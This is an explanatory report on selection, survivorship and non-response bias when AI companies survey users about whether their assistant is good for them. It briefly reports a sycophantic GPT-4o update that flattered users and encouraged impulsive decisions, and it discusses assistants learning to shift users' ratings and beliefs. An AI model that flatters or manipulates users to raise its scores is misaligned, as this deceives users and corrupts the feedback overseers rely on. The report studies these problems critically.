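# Gaming and selection bias when an AI system measures its own users' endorsement

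## What is measured when an assistant's users are asked whether they endorse it

An endorsement rate is the share of an AI assistant's users who judge that using it is good for them. Companies that make assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini constantly collect users' opinions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, pop-up questions and surveys. They use the answers to decide which version to release and, in part, to train the next one, and they sometimes publish them.

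Errors in measuring users' endorsement matter more for an assistant than for a spreadsheet program. People now use assistants in parts of life where "is this good for me?" is a serious question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University in the United States, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI systems. An assistant also talks to the people who are about to rate it, so it could influence their ratings.

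### Engagement, satisfaction and endorsement

Reports about how users feel often conflate four things. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or return visits, which a company can get from its own logs without asking users. Momentary satisfaction is whether a user liked the reply or conversation they just had, which is roughly what a thumbs-up records. The other two are kinds of endorsement, a user's judgement that their use of the assistant is good for them. Stated endorsement is what the user says when asked. Reflective endorsement is the judgement the same user would give if they were informed, unhurried and able to see the consequences.

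*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, uses a standard close to reflective endorsement. Acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". There is nothing wrong with giving code to someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but doing so may be a disservice if that person has said they want to become a better programmer, even though the logs would look identical in both cases.

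The four can differ completely within one person. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. One writer had started about a year earlier, for fun, and was soon spending whole nights talking to bots, sometimes into the early morning, a few hours before work. They had wanted to stop for a long time but kept putting it off. Eventually they cancelled their subscription and removed everything to do with chatbots from their devices.

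This person was close to an ideal customer by any engagement measure, and would probably have clicked a thumbs-up button at midnight too. It is harder to guess how they would have answered a survey. They hid the habit from everyone out of shame, so even if asked directly they might have given a more favourable answer than the true one. Their reflective judgement is clear because they acted on it.

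Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, so their collection shows that such users exist but not how common they are. Sara Megan Kay, by contrast, is a heavy user who has thought about her use and approves of it. She took up the companion app Replika in 2021 and now uses several AI tools to talk to a character she calls her husband. She told the reporters of Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) that most people who choose AI for companionship, herself included, "know exactly what we are getting into". In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues studied 318 posts by teenagers, many of whom were struggling to cut down. They still repeat earlier researchers' warning that high use does no harm unless it brings distress or impairment. Minutes of use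 therefore can't show either that users endorse an assistant or that they don't.

Satisfaction fails as a stand-in for a different reason. Users often can't yet see how things will turn out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take personal decisions out of their hands. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Some transcripts also contained signs that one of these things had actually happened. Where users had sent messages the assistant wrote for them, or otherwise acted against their own values, many voiced regret and the approval rate fell well below average. Where users had come to believe something false, the rate stayed above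 average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The comparison is loose because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. But the pattern is what one would expect if people rate what they can see.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how hard each person's version tried to be a friend. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. They never rated the friendlier versions more helpful. People with those versions felt sadder when conversations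 ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health. A company could have reported the first-day engagement ratings, the helpfulness ratings or the sadness at parting as "how users feel about the product", and reached a different conclusion with each.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on decades of psychology and economics to explain why the measures diverge. They describe preferences as layered, with short-term wants on top, followed by practical goals, commitments about what sort of person to be, and then values. Clicks and minutes mostly reflect the top layer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a formal model of online platforms in which each user has conflicting preferences. In this model, maximising engagement fails to maximise what users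 value, however well the platform measures engagement. Platforms have noticed this problem, and some have added surveys about happiness or satisfaction to their behavioural data.

Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, though the odds were the same. If asking helps to create the answer, some users probably have no settled judgement for even a good question to uncover. Reflective endorsement is still a useful idea, because a view that survives information and time is a better guide than one that doesn't. The user above who chatted every night, for example, had a stable view long before acting on it. But reflective endorsement is a standard for judging survey answers,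 and no survey measures it directly.

### What a complete claim has to specify

The claim "80% of users endorse the assistant" can't be checked unless it specifies the target population (the people the figure is supposed to describe), what question was asked, when, and by whom. Each of these can change the figure substantially.

Take the population. *Learning from AVA* (2026) is an evaluation of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research. Of 100 people who answered a pop-up survey, 72% were satisfied and would recommend it to a colleague. Of all the people who used AVA, 73.4% came for a single session. One visit is no proof of disappointment, since a person may get what they need and have no reason to return. But "72% of users" could mean the people on hand to answer a pop-up or everyone who ever tried the thing, and most readers will assume the larger group. (Counting only those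 who stayed is survivorship bias, which the next section takes up.)

The question matters just as much when the respondents stay the same. The Elon centre asked 1,000 Americans who use AI for social and emotional purposes a long list of questions. Of these respondents, 59% agreed that AI gives them the support they need and 51% that it helps them feel better when stressed or upset. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. A press office could quote these results accurately under either a favourable or a dismissive headline. None of these items measures endorsement in the sense above, either, because a person can get support from something, and miss it badly, while wishing they had never started using it.

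Endorsement can depend on when users are asked, and an early score may reflect only a first impression. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial that compared an AI chatbot for setting personal goals with a written questionnaire and with no support. The trial included a net promoter score, a common business measure of how likely someone is to recommend a product. At the first measurement, the chatbot led the questionnaire by 0.52 standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely individual scores spread) and the no-support group by 0.86. By the second, its lead over the no-support group had fallen to 0.32, and its lead over the questionnaire was no longer statistically significant.

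Most reports leave out who asked the question and through what channel. This matters because whoever controls the interface decides which answers users can give. In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing a pop-up that suggested breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reproduces the pop-up, which had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It was a reminder rather than a survey, but neither button let users say that they had wasted their evening.

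*Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports that 65% of US adults have never used one. It specifies the population, the question ("Have you ever used AI companion apps?"), the date (May 11, 2026), the number of respondents (1,000) and how the company recruited them. It also gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, though this covers only random sampling error and none of the errors this report is about. An equally specific endorsement claim might say that, six months after signing up, X% of the adults who opened an account in March would answer yes if a polling firm with no tie to the company asked them, "All things considered, is your use of this assistant good for you?" If a claim omits any of these details, readers have to guess them, and they usually guess in the company's favour.

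### Why companies want the figure

The most immediate use of users' endorsement is in product decisions. Before releasing a new version, a company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, did well on this test, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company followed the users' reactions and released the update. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it within days.

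User opinion also serves as a training signal. The same update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards that shape the model, a practice whose effects are covered in a later section. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current training still relies on in-the-moment preferences and so misses slow harms. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise, which thumbs-up ratings would not detect. *Position* (2026) calls on companies to offer a mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, using signals such as reduced regret.

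These are good arguments, but if endorsement becomes the respectable alternative to engagement, the endorsement figure will matter much more, including in what companies say publicly when critics, regulators or parents ask whether the product is harmful. OpenAI's August 2025 post says to users, "Our goals are aligned with yours", reasoning that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe long term. They often will, but the Reddit writer with the sleepless nights also had a subscription. A company that earns more when people stay benefits from hearing that staying is good for them, and it typically also picks the sample, writes the question and decides whether anyone outside sees the result.

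### Bias, gaming and influence

Error can come from who is counted, when they are asked, how the question is put and who asks it. A complete claim states all four, which lets a reader spot these problems. But stating them cannot reveal whether the assistant has already changed users' answers. A survey could ask every user a fair question at a sensible time and still record a judgement that the assistant had persuaded them to make.

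Bias is error that pushes a figure in one direction and doesn't shrink as more people respond. The most common kind here is selection bias, which arises when the people measured differ from the target population in the thing being measured. It can happen without any intent to mislead, as when a company surveys its current users because they are easy to reach.

Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. For example, a team games its score if it tries its survey pop-up at five points in a session and keeps the one that brings the highest ratings, even if everyone on the team believes they were fixing a badly timed survey.

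An assistant influences its users' answers when its own behaviour changes what they say about it. For example, it might tell a user how far they have come together, and the user then rates it higher than they otherwise would. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system has an incentive to change people whenever changing them raises its reward in training, and that it may learn to do so without its designers intending it. An assistant that helps someone through a bad year will also change what they say about it, and should. Influence is a problem when it changes users' answers without changing how much the assistant benefits them.

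When unintentional bias or most kinds of gaming distort the results, a better survey could still find the users' real judgements. But if the assistant has changed the judgements themselves, a better survey of the same users will accurately measure the changed ones.

### One thousand new users

Nobody can look up which real users would endorse their use of an AI assistant on reflection, so the next sections follow what a survey would report about an invented group for whom the answer is known. In this group, 1,000 people sign up for an assistant. On reflection, 500 of them would endorse their use of it. The rest would not, because it either did nothing for them or harmed them. The target population is all 1,000, including anyone who gives up after a day.

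## Asking only the people who chose the product and stayed

Many of the 1,000 people who sign up in the hypothetical group will stop using the product within months. Companies mostly survey the users they still have, because a pop-up reaches only people who open the app. If those who stayed differ from those who left in what the survey measures, the result has survivorship bias. The survey average can then be far from the average for everyone who signed up, even if every remaining user answers a fair question truthfully.

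A survey can start from a random sample and still have this problem. Since April 2026, Anthropic has run a monthly survey on AI and work. It invites a random selection of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old, through a banner on claude.ai or, for those who mainly use a phone, by email. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links about 9,700 respondents to records of their use over a few weeks and excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions. That makes sense for a study of how people work with Claude, and the company warns that its respondents don't represent the general population. But someone who stopped using Claude in March won't see a banner on claude.ai in May. The report finds that people who delegate the most to Claude are the most optimistic about their careers, but people who delegated a lot, were let down and left are probably missing from the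 data.

### How large the error is

Suppose that after six months, 350 of the invented group's 500 endorsers (70%) still use the assistant, as do 150 of the 500 others (30%). The company surveys all 500 remaining users, everyone answers honestly, and 350 say their use is good for them. The company therefore reports 70% endorsement, although the true rate for the target population is 50%.

To calculate the size of the error in general, we can give each user an endorsement score of 1 if they endorse their use and 0 otherwise, and a staying score of 1 if they stay and 0 otherwise. The average endorsement score among stayers is the share of all users who both endorse and stay, divided by the share who stay. In this group it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

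The other ingredient is covariance, a measure of how far two things go together. With scores of 0 and 1, it is the share of users who both endorse and stay, minus the share who would do both if endorsement had nothing to do with staying. Half the group endorses and half stays, so with no connection a quarter would do both. The actual share is 0.35, which makes the covariance 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. Dividing by the share who stay gives the error:

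average among stayers − average among all = Cov(endorsement, staying) / share who stay

For the invented group, this is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, which is the 20-point difference between 50% and 70%. The formula also works for ratings from 1 to 10.

The bias doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so surveying more current users doesn't reduce it. Heavy churn doesn't cause bias by itself either. If half of the endorsers and half of the others had left, the covariance would be zero and the survey would find the true 50%. The bias comes from the gap between the two groups' retention rates, and a gap of the same size causes more bias when fewer people stay. If 90% of endorsers and 50% of the others remain, the reported rate is 64%. If 50% and 10% remain, also a gap of 40 points, the reported rate is 83%, even though 70% of all users have left.

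### When contented users leave and unhappy ones stay

So far we have assumed that people who benefit tend to stay and people who don't tend to leave. That is a fair guess for many products, but people also stay or leave for other reasons, some of which shrink or reverse the bias. The true rate in every row of this table is 50%.

| What decides who stays | Endorsers who stay | Others who stay | Endorsement among remaining users |
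|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed users leave (the main example) | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| The product is hard to give up | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| An employer requires everyone to use it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The product solves the problem people came with | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Disappointed users leave, then a price rise removes half of each remaining group | 35% | 15% | 70% |

The Reddit writer who spent whole nights talking to bots used the product for about a year before cancelling, so any survey of current users during that year could have included them. If a product is hard enough to give up, it may keep a larger share of the people who regret using it than of the people who don't. The remaining users would then be less contented than the original sign-ups, and an honest survey of them would make the product look worse than it is.

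When an employer makes everyone use the assistant, nobody can leave, so a survey of current users covers the whole group and avoids the selection bias caused by people leaving. But retention is then 100% whether or not users endorse the assistant. Most general assistants have some users like this and others who can leave, so their overall retention is hard to interpret.

Satisfied users may also leave a good product because they no longer need it. Someone who uses an assistant to prepare for a citizenship test may pass and never open it again. Nobody knows how many of the single-session visitors to AVA, the policy research assistant, left because they had found their answer.

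Departures over price are harder to classify. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI assistants, most of whom they found through technology forums and professional networks. They asked paying subscribers what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of the 69 who paid for ChatGPT, 43.5% would accept the higher price and 21.7% would downgrade. Another 20.3% would move to a rival assistant, and the remaining 14.5% would give up AI tools altogether. (The downgraders might count as leavers in a survey of paying subscribers and as stayers in a survey of all users.)

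If a price rise drives out endorsers and others in equal proportion, it leaves the existing bias unchanged, as in the last row of the table. That could happen, since being short of money is different from being disappointed, and paying and free ChatGPT users in the survey were about equally satisfied. But people who get little from a product are probably quicker to drop it when the price goes up. A company could then raise its price, lose a third of its subscribers and report its highest endorsement rate ever without having improved anything. This would count as gaming even if nobody involved had thought about the survey.

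For a consumer product that people can easily leave, the bias is still most likely upward, but checking its direction requires data on the people who left.

### Departure or a change of mind

Awan and colleagues also found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer tended to be more satisfied with it. The correlation among the 139 users was weak, at 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Unhappy users may have left, leaving mostly people who liked it from the start. Or users may have come to like it more because they learned to use it well, it improved or they got used to it. The researchers favour the first explanation, but each person answered only once, so the survey can't distinguish between the two.

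Departures alone can make endorsement rise steeply with length of use, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that over another six months, 70% of the invented group's remaining endorsers and 30% of the remaining others again stay. That leaves 245 endorsers and 45 others. A chart of endorsement by length of use would then rise from 50% to 70% to 84%.

The same survey found a larger gap that may have a similar cause. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while people who came to it after another tool rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that a person's first tool sets their expectations. But most respondents who had switched to Claude or Gemini as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, and the survey asked people only about tools they had used in the past six months. Some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had presumably stopped using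 it before that period, which would raise the average among those who remained.

Anthropic (2026) faced this problem in its own usage data. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 with further controls such as country and choice of model. The researchers think people may be learning to use Claude better, but they also name survivorship bias as a possible cause, since they don't observe people who signed up a year ago and have stopped using it.

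Comparing newer and long-standing users on the same task doesn't remove the selection bias. A newcomer who asks for a financial model, gets a bad one and cancels lowers the newer users' average that month and never appears among the long-standing users. A snapshot like this also mixes people who joined at different times. Early adopters may be more technical, in which case they could have had better results from their first day.

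Following a single sign-up cohort removes the differences between early and late joiners. If the company asks the same people twice, it can also tell how much of a rise in endorsement comes from people leaving and how much comes from people changing their minds. Suppose it asks another group of 1,000 new users in their first weeks, and 500 endorse their use. Six months later 500 people remain, and 350 of them endorse their use. The company can look up what those 500 said the first time. If 350 of them had already said yes, the whole rise from 50% to 70% comes from departures. If only 250 had, the people who left were initially as positive as the people who stayed, and the whole rise comes from changes of mind. A number between 250 and 350 means that both contributed.

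The first question has to come after people have used the assistant enough to judge it but before many of them leave. These requirements conflict when people drop the product after a day. The comparison also can't show why people changed their minds. The assistant may have become more useful, or it may have influenced their answers, which a later section covers.

Matching individuals across surveys can make a large difference to the measured change in satisfaction. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reports two surveys of satisfaction among members of effective altruism, a social movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good. The first was in late 2022, just after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, and the second was a year later. The average across all respondents fell from 6.99 to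 6.77 out of 10, a drop of 0.22, but among people who could be matched across the two surveys it fell by 0.41. One possible explanation is that some of the unhappiest members had left and stopped answering, which hid nearly half of the decline. However, the matched figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no drop to a drop of 0.86, and the matched people were more satisfied than average in both years.

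### People who chose an AI and people who got one anyway

An assistant's users are a selected group even before anyone leaves, because they chose to sign up. Their endorsement figure can be used to describe people who signed up, but it's a mistake to cite it as evidence that the assistant would be good for people in general.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, separated the effect of choosing an AI from the effect of talking to one. In two experiments with the same design, American adults described a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. They were then assigned a partner largely at random for a five-minute text conversation, though people who waited three minutes without finding a human match got the AI instead. Participants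 knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, and both kinds of partner had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the combined analysis covers 944 people.

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. They also rated the conversation higher for empathy and enjoyment, and were more eager to continue it. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI were 0.52 points more satisfied than those who got a human. The AI had no statistically significant lead on the other three measures in this group.

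The AI's replies don't seem to explain the difference. The researchers had a language model grade the replies for empathy, and the grades were practically the same whether or not the person had wanted an AI. But the two groups had different expectations from the start. Those who chose the AI expected a human to be much more judgemental than the AI. Those who chose a human thought humans and AI were about equally judgemental, but expected far more emotional support from the human.

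An assistant's users resemble the people who chose the AI. A survey limited to that group would find a satisfaction advantage for the AI more than twice as large as the one among people who had wanted a human. Disappointment at not getting their choice can't fully explain this difference, because people who got a human rated the conversation about the same whichever partner they had wanted. But only the partner was assigned at random, so it remains unclear whether choosing the AI improved the experience or whether the people who choose it just like AI more. The human partners were also weak competition, since they were strangers who wrote about 15 words per turn, while the AI wrote 57.

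After the conversation, participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect held whether people had first wanted an AI or a human. So people can become more willing to use a product that they didn't choose and that they rated no higher than the alternative on most measures, which makes willingness to use something again poor evidence of endorsement.

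Most of the 25-point gap appears to come from people who became more open to talking to a stranger after doing so, rather than from people the AI won over. Among participants who talked to a human, the share preferring an AI fell from 62% before the conversation to 46% afterwards. Among those who talked to the AI, the share was 68% beforehand and hardly changed. Participants also found their human partners less judgemental than they had expected.

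The fourth study by Shi and colleagues, a collaboration with OpenAI, lasted 28 days. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, they said whom they would talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one option. The share picking AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share picking a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

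The topic made a large difference. The share picking AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended group, but fell from 20.2% to 19.0% in the impersonal group. The share picking a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group and 1.5 points in the impersonal group. Because the topics were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI change people's stated preferences. The researchers didn't track whether these conversations also change whom people actually turn to.

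Selection may have crept into this study as well. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 reached the final analysis, mostly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys. Chance should have made the groups similar at the start, yet 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the impersonal group already favoured AI. If the groups had about 330 people each, luck would rarely produce a difference that large. Perhaps people who disliked discussing private matters with ChatGPT were more likely to drop out when the study required it. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences and still found the shift, but the adjustment can't reveal how the missing people would have reacted. (Loss of participants in trials comes up again in a later section.)

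### A year with Character.AI

Some people keep an AI companion for much longer than a month. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, invented friends and romantic partners. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of them again. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for company, how much they confided in them and how their lives were going.

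People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, when they were also more likely to use them for company and confide in them. People with more intensive use at follow-up had slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and use (the standardised coefficient was −0.08, compared with 0.75 for earlier well-being). Less time with other people in person statistically explained part of the link. Zhang and colleagues measured use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led to more chatbot use. Well-being is also different from endorsement, since a lonely person may be right that a chatbot is good for them.

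The study lost 62.9% of its participants between the two surveys. About 700 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not contact them. The people who returned differed from those who did not, even though leaving Prolific has no obvious connection with Character.AI. Other things being equal, people who had used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being, while single people were more likely to return.

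These differences make a simple comparison of the two surveys misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale, but the first average covers all 1,182 people and the second only those who returned. Because the happier people were less likely to return, the average would have fallen somewhat even if nobody's life had changed, so the fall alone doesn't show that a year of Character.AI makes people less happy.

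Pride in using the chatbots, the closest thing in the study to endorsement, dropped from 4.03 to 2.84. Departures probably explain part of this drop too, because pride was one of the seven items in the measure of intensive use, and people who scored high on that measure were less likely to come back. In both cases, losing people made the later averages look worse, the opposite of what happens in the invented group.

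Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so a pop-up from the company would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues kept these former users in the main analysis and counted their current use as zero. When they repeated the analysis without them, the coefficient linking intensive use to lower well-being went from −0.08 to −0.12, which left the conclusion unchanged but made the estimated association stronger.

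Even this study recruited only people who had kept using the product. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, which excluded anyone who tried it for a week and hated it. About half had been users for over a year.

### Estimating what the leavers would have said

The endorsement rate for everyone who signed up is a weighted average of the rates among stayers and leavers. For the invented group, that is half of 70% plus half of 30%, or 50%. The company knows how many people left and can find out the stayers' rate, but it doesn't know the leavers' rate. It can therefore conclude only that the true figure is between 35%, if no leaver endorses their use, and 85%, if all of them do.

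One way to narrow this range is to infer the missing answers from the distribution of the answers received. A reader of Rethink Priorities' results noticed that, between the two surveys, fewer people gave the movement a 9 or 10 and more gave it a 3, 4 or 5. But the 2s hadn't increased and the 1s had almost vanished, although one would expect both to have grown too. The reader suspected that the most dissatisfied people had left, and proposed a rough correction that assumes the lowest scores had really grown as much as the scores from 3 to 5 and adds the missing people back in.

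The idea is sensible but fragile. The second survey had 398 respondents and very few had ever chosen the lowest scores, so chance could explain the pattern. Dissatisfied people may also be keener to answer, as Rethink Priorities pointed out. The corrected average also depends heavily on how many missing people are assumed. If they would have averaged 1.5, the satisfaction score would fall from 6.77 to about 6.2 with a tenth of the full group missing, and to 5.7 with a fifth missing.

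Zhang and colleagues used a more formal method, the Heckman correction. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from information available at the start, including age, well-being, intensity of use and number of tasks completed on Prolific. They then used these estimates to adjust the later results for the kinds of people who tended to drop out. The method works best when some factor affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. The number of past Prolific tasks, which was the strongest predictor of returning, is a good candidate. But the correction relies on assumptions about unmeasured causes of dropout, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't remove all the bias.

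The most direct remedy is to ask the people who left. A company usually still has their email addresses, and a small sample is enough. If it surveyed a random 100 of the 500 leavers in the invented group, it would find that about 30 endorse their use, give or take 8 or 9. Combined with the stayers' 70%, that would give an overall estimate within about 5 points of the true 50%. This only works if the leavers reply, and people who have given up on a product have little reason to answer the company's emails.

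## Who answers when everyone is invited

People who have given up on an assistant rarely answer its maker's emails, and most people who still use it don't answer surveys either. When a pop-up interrupts what they are doing, they close it. If the people who close it hold different opinions from the people who fill it in, the result has non-response bias, the error that comes from measuring only those who chose to answer.

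A survey can also miss people because it has no way of reaching them, which is called coverage error. A pop-up on a website misses everyone who uses only the phone app. Strictly, a survey of current users that is meant to describe everyone who signed up also has a coverage error, because it can't reach the people who left. But it helps to treat survivorship bias separately because the remedies differ. A company has to find the people who left, add a second channel for active users the pop-up can't reach, and persuade those who saw the question and ignored it to answer.

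In the hypothetical group, 500 of the 1,000 people who signed up still use the assistant, and 350 of them (70%) endorse their use. Suppose the company sends all 500 the same survey invitation, and 20% of the endorsers and 10% of the others respond, all truthfully. The company receives 70 yeses and 15 noes, and reports that 82% of respondents endorse their use.

The distortion depends on the ratio between the two response rates. Among the remaining users there are about 2.3 endorsers for every non-endorser. Endorsers answer twice as often, so there are about 4.7 yeses for every no, and 82% of the answers are yes. Departures had already shifted the ratio in the same way, from 1 to 1 among the people who signed up to 2.3 to 1 among those who stayed. The two biases multiply, so a moderate amount of each can produce a figure far from the truth.

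Raising the response rate reduces the bias only if it brings the two groups' rates proportionally closer together. If 40% of endorsers and 20% of the others answered, the company would have twice as many answers and still report 82%. At 60% and 50%, it would report 74%. A low response rate doesn't prove a result is wrong, either. If a tenth of each group answered, the survey would find about 70%.

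### Why more answers don't help

A company with millions of users can collect an enormous number of answers, and a large sample looks reassuring. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that explains why it shouldn't be. Applied to a survey of opinion, it is:

error = correlation between answering and opinion × √(share who did not answer / share who answered) × spread of opinion

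The correlation measures how strongly opinion is linked to whether people answer. It is zero if endorsers and others are equally likely to respond, and positive if endorsers are more likely to. The middle term shrinks as more people answer, from about 10 if 1% of the population answers to 0.5 if 80% do and zero if everybody does. The last term is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population. If everyone agreed, it would be zero and a single answer would be enough. For a yes-or-no question, it is largest when opinion is evenly split.

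For the 500 remaining users, the correlation is 0.122, the middle term is √(0.83 / 0.17) = 2.21 and the spread is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458. Their product is 0.12, the difference between 70% and 82%. The formula is the previous section's covariance equation with answering in place of staying. It is exact and assumes nothing about how people came to be in the sample, but it assumes that the recorded answers are true.

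The formula does not include the number of respondents. Suppose a company had 10 million current users who behaved exactly like the 500. It would receive 1.7 million answers and again find 82% endorsement, with a conventional margin of error of 0.06 points, but the true figure would still be 70%. A random sample of 14 users would typically come about as close to the truth, if all 14 answered.

Random sampling works because chance decides whose opinion gets recorded, which keeps the correlation close to zero. Meng compares it to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, a spoonful is enough, however big the pot. But inviting people at random isn't enough if they then decide whether to answer.

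Even a tiny correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng used survey data on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between being recorded in the data and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate his support no more accurately than a true random sample of about 400.

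### Three surveys with a known right answer

Surveys about vaccination can be checked because health authorities count doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Answers per round | Whom it could invite | Share of invitees who took part | Error in mid-May 2021 |
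|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 | Active Facebook users | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 | Households with a known mobile number or email address | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 | Members of a panel recruited by post | 50% | 4.2 points |

Both big surveys overestimated vaccination, and their margins of error were so narrow that they almost never included the true figure. The small survey's margin included it in 10 of 11 rounds. In April 2021, the Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million answers a week, but its estimate was less accurate than one expected from a random sample of 10 people.

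Both big surveys had coverage gaps as well as low response rates. About a fifth of the households on the Census Bureau's address list had no mobile number or email address on file, so the bureau couldn't invite them. Ipsos, the polling company behind the small survey, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither at home. In one March round, these members made up 21 of 995 respondents, yet leaving them out would have raised the vaccination estimate by half a percentage point.

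The usual remedy for an unbalanced sample is weighting, which counts answers from under-represented groups more heavily. The Census survey weighted by education and race, among other things, and was still off by 14 points. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points. To see how much the weights mattered, Bradley and colleagues reweighted the March round of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone. The reweighted survey overstated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey from the same period overstated it by 11. So most of the difference must have come from who was in the sample, or perhaps from the question's wording, which also differed.

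Weighting would have the same weakness in a survey of an assistant's users. A company can adjust for country, age or subscription type, but if contented 30-year-olds answer more often than discontented ones, giving 30-year-olds the right total weight leaves the bias in place.

A company can trust the trend in an inflated endorsement figure only if the bias stays constant from month to month, and in the vaccine surveys it did not. In January 2021 the surveys were wrong by only a few points, but the errors of the two big ones then grew until May, so both exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. People's survey habits need not have changed. Early on, vaccination depended mostly on who was eligible. As it became a matter of choice, it may have become more closely linked to the traits that make people answer surveys.

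Small surveys aren't automatically better. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

### What the silent could have said

The economist Charles Manski has argued that researchers should begin with the full range of results the data allow, before making assumptions about the missing answers. Of the 1,000 people in the invented group, 70 said yes, 15 said no and 915 didn't answer, because they had either left or ignored the survey. The endorsement rate could be anywhere from 7%, if all 915 would have said no, to 98.5%, if all would have said yes.

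These are called worst-case bounds, and the distance between them always equals the share of people whose answers are missing, which is 91.5% here. The previous section's range of 35% to 85% was narrower because it assumed that everyone who stayed had answered. Even for just the 500 current users, the bounds are now 14% and 97%.

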